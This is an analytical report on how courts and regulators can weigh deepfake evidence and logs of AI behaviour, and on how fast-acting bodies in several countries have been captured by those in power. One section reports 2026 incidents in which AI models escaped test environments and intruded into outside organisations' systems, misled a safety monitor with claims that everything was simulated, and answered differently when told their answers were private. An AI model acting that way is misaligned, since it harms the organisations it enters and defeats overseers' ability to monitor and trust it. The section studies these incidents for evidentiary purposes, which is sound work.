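Canadian guidance sensibly advises judges not to accept an unsupported claim that a recording is fake merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration, as Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. In one Ontario case, the court rejected unsupported claims that police body camera footage had been manipulated.

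### The American rules that nobody has adopted

American federal courts may eventually get a formal test from Federal Rule of Evidence 901(c), which is still a working draft (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A party who says that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. At present, that side needs only enough evidence for a jury to be able to find the item authentic.

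In May 2026 the committee decided that no such rule was needed yet, since few courts had encountered the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). That figure is weak reassurance, because it could not include fakes that nobody challenged. But the committee wants to keep a finished text ready, which is better than starting to draft one after a scandal.

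A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party offers at trial without an expert, and would probably apply to a detector's score. The May version ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. The committee held this proposal back too, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest effective date for any version more than three years away. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

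These rules are for trials, and American judges apply evidence rules more loosely when considering interim orders, so neither would settle a case on the eve of a vote. Fast bodies could still usefully borrow one idea from the draft on deepfakes, which requires whoever alleges fakery to produce some evidence first. Where a judge can reverse the burden of proof, as in Brazil's election courts, a single flag from a detection tool should not be enough to do so if only 2% of recordings are fake.

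Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose an easier first step, in which whoever challenges a recording gives a specific reason to suspect AI. This suits a one-day procedure better, as long as "it doesn't sound like me" doesn't count as one.

### After an hour, a day and a week

The table suggests what a body could reasonably conclude as the evidence comes in. It assumes that the case depends on authenticity.

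| Time | Evidence | What the body may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Readable AI watermark | AI made or altered the file, perhaps only slightly |
| One hour | Valid signature from a known camera or newsroom, with no AI edits recorded | Probably genuine, unless someone filmed a screen |
| One hour | Original footage found, and the clip differs from it | Altered; the body can rule on what the change means |
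| One hour | Detector flags, but no watermark or original | Suspicious; perhaps enough for a label or a one-day block if such complaints are usually true |
| One hour | No watermark, no signature, no flag | Still uncertain, especially for poor audio; no reason to block it |
| One day | Flags, a voice comparison and the speaker's travel records all point to a fake | Probably fake; removal until a fuller hearing |
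| One day | Flags, but the detector also flags similar genuine recordings | The flags are worthless; decide on the other evidence |
| One day | Analysts disagree or cannot tell | Unknown; weigh the harm of each mistake and prefer a label to removal |
| One week | Earliest copy, witnesses and analysts using different methods agree | A firm finding, in either direction |
| One week | No earlier copy, poor sound, analysts still undecided | Not proved; end any block |

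Leaked calls may often fall in the last row. Waiting longer will help only if someone finds a better copy or a new witness. Otherwise, continuing the block would let the complainant win without proving his case. An anonymous uploader's silence should count as only weak evidence of a fake, because people who leak genuine recordings also hide.

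## What evidence shows what an AI system did?

Unlike a disputed recording, which stays the same, an AI system can answer the same request differently twice in a minute, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. The evidence needed also depends on the complaint. One person may say that a chatbot produced a certain picture, another that it produces thousands of such pictures, and a third that an AI agent broke into her company's network.

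| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt and output | The system did this once | Faked screenshot; hidden earlier messages or failed attempts | Minutes |
| Repeat test by an outsider | The system still does it | A clean result may be luck, or the company may have changed the system | Hours |
| Sample of public outputs | How common the output is | Biased sample, loose definition, misjudged images; private outputs missing | Days to weeks |
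| Matched requests about two people or groups | The system treats them differently | Tester may choose wordings that exaggerate the gap | Hours |
| Provider's logs | What the system did, when and for whom | Provider decides what to keep, search and disclose | A day at best, often months |

### One output and fifty clean tries

Most complaints start with a screenshot, which is weak evidence because anyone can alter the text of a web page before capturing it. A link to the conversation on the provider's own site is much better, and so is a screen recording that runs from login to output. The judge needs the whole conversation, because a user could tell a chatbot to end every reply with an insult and then show only the last reply.

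An AI system's own account of what it did is nearly worthless as evidence. According to Tech Policy Press, a woman who sued over a deepfake said Grok denied making it and claimed it could not make images at all. A chatbot often cannot access a record of its past outputs, so it generates a plausible answer instead.

When an outsider repeats the prompt, one forbidden output can be enough evidence, as in the Amsterdam case. Finding none proves much less. If the output appears in 2% of tries, the chance of seeing none in n tries is 0.98ⁿ, which is 98% for one try and 36% for 50. A tester needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once. After 50 tries without it, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. Even a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of forbidden images from a tool that makes millions.

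This arithmetic holds only if the system stays the same and the tester's prompts resemble those of real users, who keep inventing new ones. A company that reads the prompts in a court filing can block those exact words and then invite the judge to try them, so the complainant should also give the court prompts that the company has not seen.

An AI system's output can change within weeks. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, found that about half of the images it sampled from Grok's public account on X in late December 2025 showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Test results can therefore depend heavily on the date of the test. Testers also need to record which version they tested, because the new safeguards did not reach Grok's own app.

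Pairs of matched requests, like those that exposed Meta AI's unequal treatment of Lula and Bolsonaro, partly solve this problem. The tester alternates between the two versions within the same hour, so that any change to the system affects both. The company can object that the tester picked wordings that happened to trigger a filter. The best answer is for the tester to settle the list of prompts before the test starts and let the company add some of its own.

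### How to count three million images

An outsider can estimate how often a system produces harmful output by sampling what it has published, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) did when it estimated that Grok had generated 3 million sexualised images.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified the sample, and people checked every image that seemed to show a child, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, including 101 of children. Multiplying those shares by the total number of images gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

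The margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n images, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000) ≈ 0.0066.

The margin of sampling error is about two-thirds of a percentage point, or 31,000 images, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is proportionally much less certain because it relies on only 101 images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

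The classifier's errors add more uncertainty than sampling does. Its F1 score was 95%. If all its errors were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million; if all were misses, it would be about 3.3 million. That range is ten times as wide as the one from sampling. Law360's article on a lawsuit against xAI, *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*, gives the sample size as 200,000, ten times the real figure. A sample that large would have cut the sampling margin to about 10,000 images, but it would not have narrowed the range from classifier errors.

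The definition of a sexualized image matters most, because CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts. It therefore could not distinguish a stranger's altered photograph from a picture of an invented person, and it would also have counted a woman's picture of herself that she asked Grok to put in a bikini. The estimate of three million therefore does not measure how often Grok undressed people without consent, and nobody outside the company can calculate that from the images alone.

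*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported a separate, more cautious estimate by The New York Times. The newspaper used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41%, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The two estimates cover different people and periods, so they do not conflict. Either number is more than enough for a judge deciding whether to restrain the tool, but if a law set a fine for each image, the difference would greatly change the total.

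CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, two weeks after the period ended, but rougher figures came much sooner. AI Forensics collected 20,000 Grok images on 2 January and published its results three days later in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). An AI model classified 53% of the images as showing minimal clothing, and a manual check of 100 images supported this. A check that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to establish that the share was roughly half. On 7 January, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. A judge could have had usable numbers before X limited the tool to paying users.

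Samples can also show whether a platform is removing harmful content. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. Even where X had removed the post, the image still opened from its direct link.

Outside researchers can count only the material they can access. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes that all of CCDH's images came from public posts on X. CCDH's total therefore leaves out everything users made privately in the Grok app. Platforms can also make collection difficult or expensive. X sued CCDH in 2023 over data it had gathered on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual AI images made without consent.

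### What the logs showed after the 2026 intrusions

An AI agent working inside a private network produces no public posts for outsiders to sample, so the evidence of what it did is mostly in logs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests.

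Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, found three incidents within a day. Claude had entered the real systems of three outside organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions.

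That quick search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Reading the logs took a day, but the January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months.

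The logs recorded in detail what the models did. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and one contained 1,881 actions, far more than a judge could read and understand in an afternoon.

Anthropic revised its explanation of why the models acted as they did. In July, relying on the models' working notes, it said they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the notes. It had shown separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and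 recklessness.

A court should therefore trust the record of a system's actions more than its stated reasons. Software that reads those reasons can be misled by them, just as a person can. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. Questioning the model afterwards was not conclusive either. Its answers acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when the question described the answer as private.

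The reruns also show how misleading one run can be. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this among its reasons for cautious optimism. When staff later restarted the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. The reruns used simulated responses from the outside systems, so they don't reproduce the original conditions exactly, but they suggest that the single real run made the model look safer than it was.

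Much of this still rests on Anthropic's own account. The company chose which records to search, relied heavily on AI models to read and grade them, and could not check every result by hand. It did publish several findings that embarrassed it, and its finding that Claude never tried to conceal evidence may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm that finding from the one lightly edited transcript the company published. METR's agreement gives it broad access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

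One account came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. This was a separate incident, so the report cannot verify the other four, but it shows that a public body can keep its own records of what a model does.

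### Saving the evidence before the repair

A company that discovers a dangerous fault should fix it at once, but the fix may destroy the only version of the system that shows what went wrong. A court can prevent this by ordering the company to save a copy before making the repair. Such an order burdens the company little, so under Posner's formula even a fairly weak claim justifies it. Ten days after the launch, the European Commission ordered X to keep documents on Grok. It could reasonably have done so on the day of the first credible complaint.

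The order has to cover filters and hidden instructions as well as the model, because they also determine what users get. A useful order would name the model version, those filters and instructions, the record of later changes, and the prompts, outputs and actions with their times. For an agent, it should also cover the environment in which the agent ran. The company can give the court a hash of the saved files the same day so the court can detect any later alteration, but the hash does not prove that the logs were complete when they were saved.

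An overly broad preservation order harms people who have nothing to do with the case. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to erase, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright suit. OpenAI had to do this for more than four months. In an urgent case the court can usually limit the order to one feature, a few accounts and a range of dates.

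### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some laws require companies to report serious incidents even if nobody has complained. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act (*Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets different deadlines for different harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models. The table gives the two state laws' deadlines as agreed when their governors signed them in 2025.

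| Law | Deadline | Clock starts when the company | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; otherwise 15 days | Becomes aware of the incident | August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | Discovers the incident | January 2026 |
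| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Digital Policy Alert lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026, and Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the July 2026 amendments did not change any date they did not mention. But those amendments postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until those rules apply, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

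An image tool or a general-purpose agent may not count as high-risk even then. Developers of the most powerful general models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline in days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little more willing to report early.

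Most categories of reportable incident under SB 53 require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's intrusions may not have qualified. Companies can also report badly. Lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, who represent victims suing xAI, allege that the company repeatedly failed to properly report child abuse images made with Grok.

Under all three laws, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of an incident. A 15-day limit on the incidents that Anthropic found on 24 July would have run until 8 August, and the company published its account well before that date. When it did, the earliest incidents were already about three months old. A shorter deadline would not have helped, but a duty to monitor security tests while they run might have.

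Once a company knows of an incident, an early report can still be very useful to a body that has to act fast. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which could give the time of the incident, the version involved and whether the system is still running, and leave the cause for later. The company must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, which is quick for a regulator but a long time if an agent is still active.

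### Who could check a company's account in a day?

Nobody could check the whole account in that time. The AI Office has the broadest legal powers. The European Union's amending regulation (2026) makes it the only body that supervises providers under the AI Act for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and for those built into the largest platforms. The regulation also requires providers of high-risk systems in either group to report incidents to the Office. The Office can demand information and inspect remotely or on site, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that resists risks a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But an inspector who doesn't already know how the company stores its logs will probably learn little in a day.

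The UK AI Security Institute and METR have staff who can test these models, but METR needed an agreement with Anthropic before it could start its investigation, and negotiating one would take more than a day. A court that wants overnight help from either group would need to settle access, confidentiality and payment in advance.

An expert can make a narrower check by comparing the company's log with records the company does not control, such as the affected organisation's server logs, a cloud provider's traffic records or the complainant's saved output. If the complainant has a picture made at 14:07 and the log has no entry for that time, either the log is incomplete or the picture did not come from the system. The affected organisation can often search its records fastest, once somebody has told it where to look.

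The expert can also run the saved version of a chatbot a few hundred times in an afternoon. For an agent whose runs last 10 to 34 hours, one complete rerun may take more than a day. The expert would have to restart the agent just before the disputed action, as Anthropic did. That is possible only if the company has kept both the log and the right version of the model.

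## What keeps a fast body from serving those in power?

Reliable logs and careful analysts don't help if the decision-maker doesn't want to decide correctly. A body that can order the removal of a fake recording of a candidate within a day can order the removal of a genuine one just as fast. The body's own rules may let those in power get such an order without bribing or threatening anyone.

A government that appoints judges and decides where they work next can usually influence their rulings without asking. A body that accepts complaints only from officials will address only their grievances, and one that can open cases without a complaint can choose its own targets. A vague offence such as harming public order can cover almost any criticism. People can't contest an order that is kept secret from them. If the review ends after the election, even a fair one restores the post when few people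 still need it.

| System | Who decides first | Grounds | Are orders public? | Who reviews them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, POFMA | A minister | A false statement of fact, and the public interest | Yes | The minister, then the High Court |
| Turkey, Article 8/A | The regulator or a peace judge | National security, public order, health and similar grounds | Usually not | Another peace judge, then the Constitutional Court |
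| India, Sahyog portal | An official | Any unlawful content | No | A High Court, if somebody sues |
| Brazil, Supreme Court inquiries | One justice | Suspected crimes against the court or democracy | Often sealed | Colleagues on the same court |
| Romania, 2024 annulment | The Constitutional Court | A general duty to oversee presidential elections | Yes | No higher national court |

### Singapore's ministers

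Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) leaves the first decision to a minister. The minister may issue a correction direction if a statement of fact is false and correcting it is in the public interest, according to MDDI (2024), the country's digital ministry. The recipient must add a notice that the statement is false, but may leave the original online. During election campaigns, senior civil servants chosen by the ministers hold this power instead.

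The government had issued 146 correction directions in 92 cases by July 2026, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). The office does not say how many concerned opposition politicians or critics. But MDDI told parliament in 2026 that one critical news site, The Online Citizen, and its affiliated pages had received 25 in six years, about 17% of the total. The first four cases, in late 2019, all concerned opposition politicians, an opposition party or a government critic. During the pandemic, 21 of 38 cases were about COVID-19.

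Critics may publish more falsehoods, so these shares do not prove bias. The ministry says The Online Citizen has published more falsehoods, and that this history justified making it pay for a correction in print as well. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the government can start a case against a minister who says something false.

Ministers also rule on claims about their colleagues. In January 2025 a minister in the Prime Minister's Office ordered a correction to an article about the new prime minister in East Asia Forum, an academic site, as the POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2025) records. A month later Edwin Tong, the second minister for law, ordered corrections to claims about 26 Ridout Road, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Directions* (2025). The state owned the house and rented it to K. Shanmugam, then Tong's senior at the ministry.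 An official inquiry had cleared Shanmugam of wrongdoing in 2023, so Tong may well have been right about the facts, but he should not have ruled on claims about his own senior colleague.

Limiting directions to statements of fact should protect opinion, but the minister also decides what counts as fact. The Online Citizen says in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that a direction of 26 March treated its inferences from parliamentary answers and enforcement patterns as false statements of fact. Polish election judges made the same kind of mistake with the letter and the booklet.

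A recipient of a Pofma direction must ask the minister to reconsider before going to court. The opposition Singapore Democratic Party received a direction in June 2024 and applied to have it changed. The minister, Shanmugam, rejected the application on 11 April 2025 (Ng, 2025, *Shanmugam rejects SDP's appeal to change Pofma directive*), 22 days before the general election.

POFMA's defenders can fairly reply that a correction adds information without removing any. For most recipients, POFMA has been much milder than a takedown system. In almost seven years, the government has never used the law to order a publisher to stop communicating a falsehood or a platform to disable one. It has, however, ordered internet providers to block sites five times and "declared" 27 websites and pages, which must then warn their readers and may not carry paid content.

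### Turkey's peace judges

Turkey involves judges in blocking online content, but this has done little to protect the government's critics. Article 8/A of Law 5651 lets the presidency or a ministry ask the telecoms regulator to block content. Internet companies have four hours to obey. The regulator then has 24 hours to send the block to a criminal judgeship of peace, a one-judge court that handles urgent measures in criminal investigations. The judge has 48 hours to rule. Police and others can also apply to the judge directly.

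The Freedom of Expression Association's *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651* identifies 1,786 blocking decisions between 2015 and 2025. The association is a campaign group whose founders are fighting such orders in court, but nobody has better figures. Turkey's Constitutional Court allows these blocks only where content is plainly unlawful and clearly threatens public order. The association found that judges applied this test in none of the 1,388 decisions issued since 2020. It counted only orders that judges granted, so its data cannot show how often they refused, but failure to apply the test in all 1,388 decisions cannot be accidental.

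On 19 March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's main rival. The authorities slowed social media for 42 hours, a restriction Freedom House also recorded. By the end of April they had blocked 985 X accounts with a combined 25.8 million followers, including İmamoğlu's account, which had 9.7 million. Half of the accounts had 2,310 followers or fewer, and two had none. An account with no followers poses little threat to public order, so the authorities appear to have blocked the accounts in bulk without considering each one.

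In July 2025 an Ankara judge used the same procedure to block 50 posts by the AI chatbot Grok as insults to the president or to religious values.

Turkey's criminal peace judges hear objections to each other's orders, which helps explain why they don't resist those in power. An objection to one judge's order goes to the judge with the next number, and an objection to the last judge's order goes to the first. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called this a "closed circuit" in its *Opinion on the Duties, Competences and Functioning of the Criminal Peace Judgeships* (2017). Colleagues who share a building and review each other's work tend to trust each other. The judges also had little time, since those in Ankara averaged 7,700 decisions a year, nearly half of them on traffic offences.

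The Council of Judges and Prosecutors chooses these judges, and Turkey's president and parliament appoint almost all of its members. The Commission concluded in 2024 that this gives the executive "complete control" over the council, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top judicial board is under ‘complete’ executive control*.

The Turkish government told the Commission that specialist judges give more consistent decisions, and that the system stops the same judge from ordering a search and later deciding guilt. It thought the workload was manageable, since judges can decide a speeding case by looking at a photograph. In 2015 the Constitutional Court added that peace judges have the same guarantees of independence as other judges. They do on paper, but how well those guarantees protect them depends on the council that enforces them.

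Higher courts have had limited success in stopping the abuse. The Constitutional Court annulled Article 9, which protected personal reputation, with effect from October 2024. Officials and businesspeople then turned to other articles. Judges blocked 127 news items under Article 8/A in 2024 and 2,118 in 2025. The blocked items included reports on the costly wedding of a senior official's son. In November 2025 a judge cited privacy to block 1,605 items about one newspaper columnist, according to Dusun-Think's *Hilal Kaplan had access blocked for 1605 pieces of content* (2025).

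The Constitutional Court also found 503 violations in older Article 9 cases, but the peace judges never held a retrial in 57% of them, according to the Freedom of Expression Association's *Conclusion and General Assessment*. Since 1 November 2026, the largest platforms have had to obey urgent Article 8/A orders within one hour.

### India's portal

Indian officials can get online content taken down without going to a judge. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block content on listed grounds, but requires written reasons and a review committee. The process under Section 79 is shorter. An official tells a platform that something is unlawful, and the platform loses its legal protection if it leaves the material up. The government's Sahyog portal automates these notices.

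Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the portal on 24 September 2025, in a 351-page judgment. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticises the judgment for upholding the government's broad powers while only nominally applying the limits in Article 19 of the constitution, which protects free speech. The judge defended the system by saying that social media cannot be left in "anarchic freedom", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. He saw no reason why platforms that do business in India should choose which of its laws to obey.

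He also held that X, as an American company, cannot rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. JURIST's *social media platform X to challenge Karnataka High Court ruling* (2025) calls this reasoning weak, partly because the right to equal treatment covers foreign companies. Under the ruling, the official's notice goes to a platform that has no right to free speech, and the user who has that right may never see the notice.

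X told the appeal court that it had received 29,118 Indian government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and obeyed 26,641 of them, or 91.49%, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X offered the figure as proof of good behaviour, but it also means officials usually got content removed without persuading a judge. The total does not separate requests about political criticism from those about fraud or child abuse, so it cannot show how many of the removals were censorship.

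The appeal has been slow. X filed it on 14 November 2025 (Plumber, 2025, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling*), and 116 days later the court was still asking the government for its response (South First, 2026, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*). By then, India had cut the deadline for obeying an order to three hours. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

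Users who go to court themselves may not get much help either. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court (2026) sent one X user's complaint back to the government's own review committee. It added that the ministry was free to monitor his posts.

### Brazil's powerful judges

Brazil's judges are independent of the president, but critics there complain that nobody restrains them. In 2019 the Supreme Court opened an inquiry into online attacks on itself without a prosecutor's request, and assigned it to Justice Alexandre de Moraes. In October 2022 Moraes was also president of the electoral court, the TSE. Ten days before that year's presidential run-off, the TSE gave the court's president the power to extend a removal order to identical posts without a new complaint, and to suspend accounts that repeatedly spread falsehoods about the election.

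Most of the resulting orders were secret until April 2024, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives published dozens of them. They required X to suspend or remove about 150 accounts, many belonging to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, and gave little or no reasoning. Brazil's Supreme Court replied that the published documents were only the instructions to the platform, and that the people affected could read the reasoned decisions. That may be true, but outsiders could not check it while the decisions were sealed.

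The dispute peaked on 30 August 2024, when Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil because it had defied his orders and refused to name a legal representative in the country. Within days, four colleagues joined him in confirming the suspension. It lasted 39 days and covered the first round of the municipal elections, so millions of people lost a place to argue about the vote.

Moraes's supporters have a strong argument that the danger was real. Bolsonaro's followers stormed the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential palace in January 2023, and the court later convicted Bolsonaro of leading a coup attempt. X had also broken a law that applies to every foreign platform. But even when the danger is real, removing a call to violence is easier to justify than suspending the whole account, which also blocks anything its owner would have posted later. And a judge should not decide cases about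 attacks on himself. The TSE has since become more careful in at least one respect. In 2026, Justice Mendonça refused to have copies of the football video blocked automatically.

### Romania's cancelled election

Romania's Constitutional Court went much further than removing a post when it annulled the entire 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities declassified intelligence notes about his online campaign. The court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, although no one had asked it to in those proceedings.

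The presidency still defends the annulment on three grounds, as Rachieru (2026) reported in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*. It says that opaque use of algorithms gave one candidate a large advantage online, that unlabelled advertising did the same, and that the candidate declared no campaign spending. It conceded that the evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling", because there had been no time to verify it fully, but said that later checks had confirmed it. The presidency has an interest in defending the annulment, since Nicușor Dan became president by winning the rerun in May 2025.

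The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) requires a court to establish serious breaches of the law that raise genuine and objective doubts about an election result before cancelling it. The court need not prove that the breaches changed the result, which would be too hard. It should hear the candidates who stand to lose, state exactly which rules they or others broke and on what evidence, and act on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances that the law clearly regulates. Classified intelligence may provide context but cannot be the only basis for the decision, because outsiders could not verify it.

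The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) stresses that the Commission did not apply this standard to the Romanian facts. Judging by the public record, the December ruling seems to fall short of it. People could read the agencies' claims in the published notes but could not test the sources behind them. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the notes contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference.

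The presidency also points out that Georgescu had 3% in the polls two weeks before the vote and then won 23%. That is suspicious, but polls can miss a candidate's supporters, as they did in Slovakia. The Commission warns that success on social media does not by itself show that a candidate broke any rule. Georgescu's declaration of zero spending is better evidence, because campaign-finance rules apply online too and investigators can check who paid for what, though they could not do so in two days.

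The European Court of Human Rights turned Georgescu away, but this is little evidence of whether the annulment was right, because the court has not applied the European right to free elections to presidential votes. Romanian lawyers remain divided. The Constitutional Court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, noted that other European courts have annulled elections, according to ACTMedia's *Ruling to annul elections was not only one of in Europe* (2026). Austria's court did so in 2016, though over specific faults in handling votes and results. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Romanian court, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026), *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*.

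The Commission wants people to challenge each violation as soon as it occurs. An order in mid-November to label the advertising and disclose who had paid for it would have been minor and soon forgotten. Because no effective order came in time, the court had to choose between accepting a doubtful result and cancelling more than nine million votes.

### The American answer

American courts prevent this kind of capture mostly by denying officials the power to decide what is false in politics. In July 2024 the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Harris, denounced the video and on 17 September signed two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned deceptive AI content about candidates, and AB 2655 required large platforms to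 handle complaints about such content and remove it.

Kohls sued within minutes. A federal judge blocked AB 2839 in 15 days and struck it down in August 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by Kohls's lawyers, gives the reasons. The law punished speech based on its viewpoint, and California had turned to censorship without first trying fact-checking and counter-speech. The law let people sue even if they had suffered no harm. It was also so vague that California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it. Requiring a disclaimer would not save the law, because a disclaimer large enough to comply would not fit on the video and would ruin the joke.

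The judge struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the judge held that a state cannot override it. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled as of late 2026.

Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where he and a state legislator challenged a similar law. In January 2025 a judge refused them an interim injunction, because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and the legislator had waited 16 months to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, so American courts have not settled how narrow a deepfake law must be to be upheld.

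Supporters of a public body reply that if no court may order a deepfake's removal, the platform decides whether to keep it, and the platform has its own interests. Musk, who owns X and was campaigning for Donald Trump, reposted Kohls's video to his followers without the parody label. X hid hundreds of Turkish opposition accounts at the Turkish government's request, but fought Brazil for months over far fewer accounts. Voters had no way to appeal when Meta AI refused almost every request for a picture of Lula.

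This reply shows that leaving the choice to companies is not neutral, but not that ministers would choose better. A user can leave X for another platform, but a government can block both. The reply is strongest where a court must give reasons and a second court can quickly overturn its decision. It is weakest in a country like Turkey, where a platform's resistance may be critics' last protection.

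### Which safeguards have worked?

No study has systematically compared these safeguards. The five countries are well known because of their disputes, so they probably make every safeguard look worse than it is.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it restrained someone | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial authorisation | A federal judge blocked California's law in 15 days | Turkish judges ignored the constitutional test 1,388 times |
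| Published orders | Singapore's critics can count and answer every direction | One outlet still received 25 |
| Narrow definition | A Paris court refused to remove a minister's exaggerated tweet | Turkish applicants switched to another article when they lost the first |
| Cross-party appointment | Appointees of rival presidents voted together in Brazil's 2026 deepfake ruling | Romania's president and two chambers each choose three judges, but an outsider had no say |
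| Automatic expiry | 16 of Singapore's 27 declarations have lapsed | A minister declared The Online Citizen again after two years |

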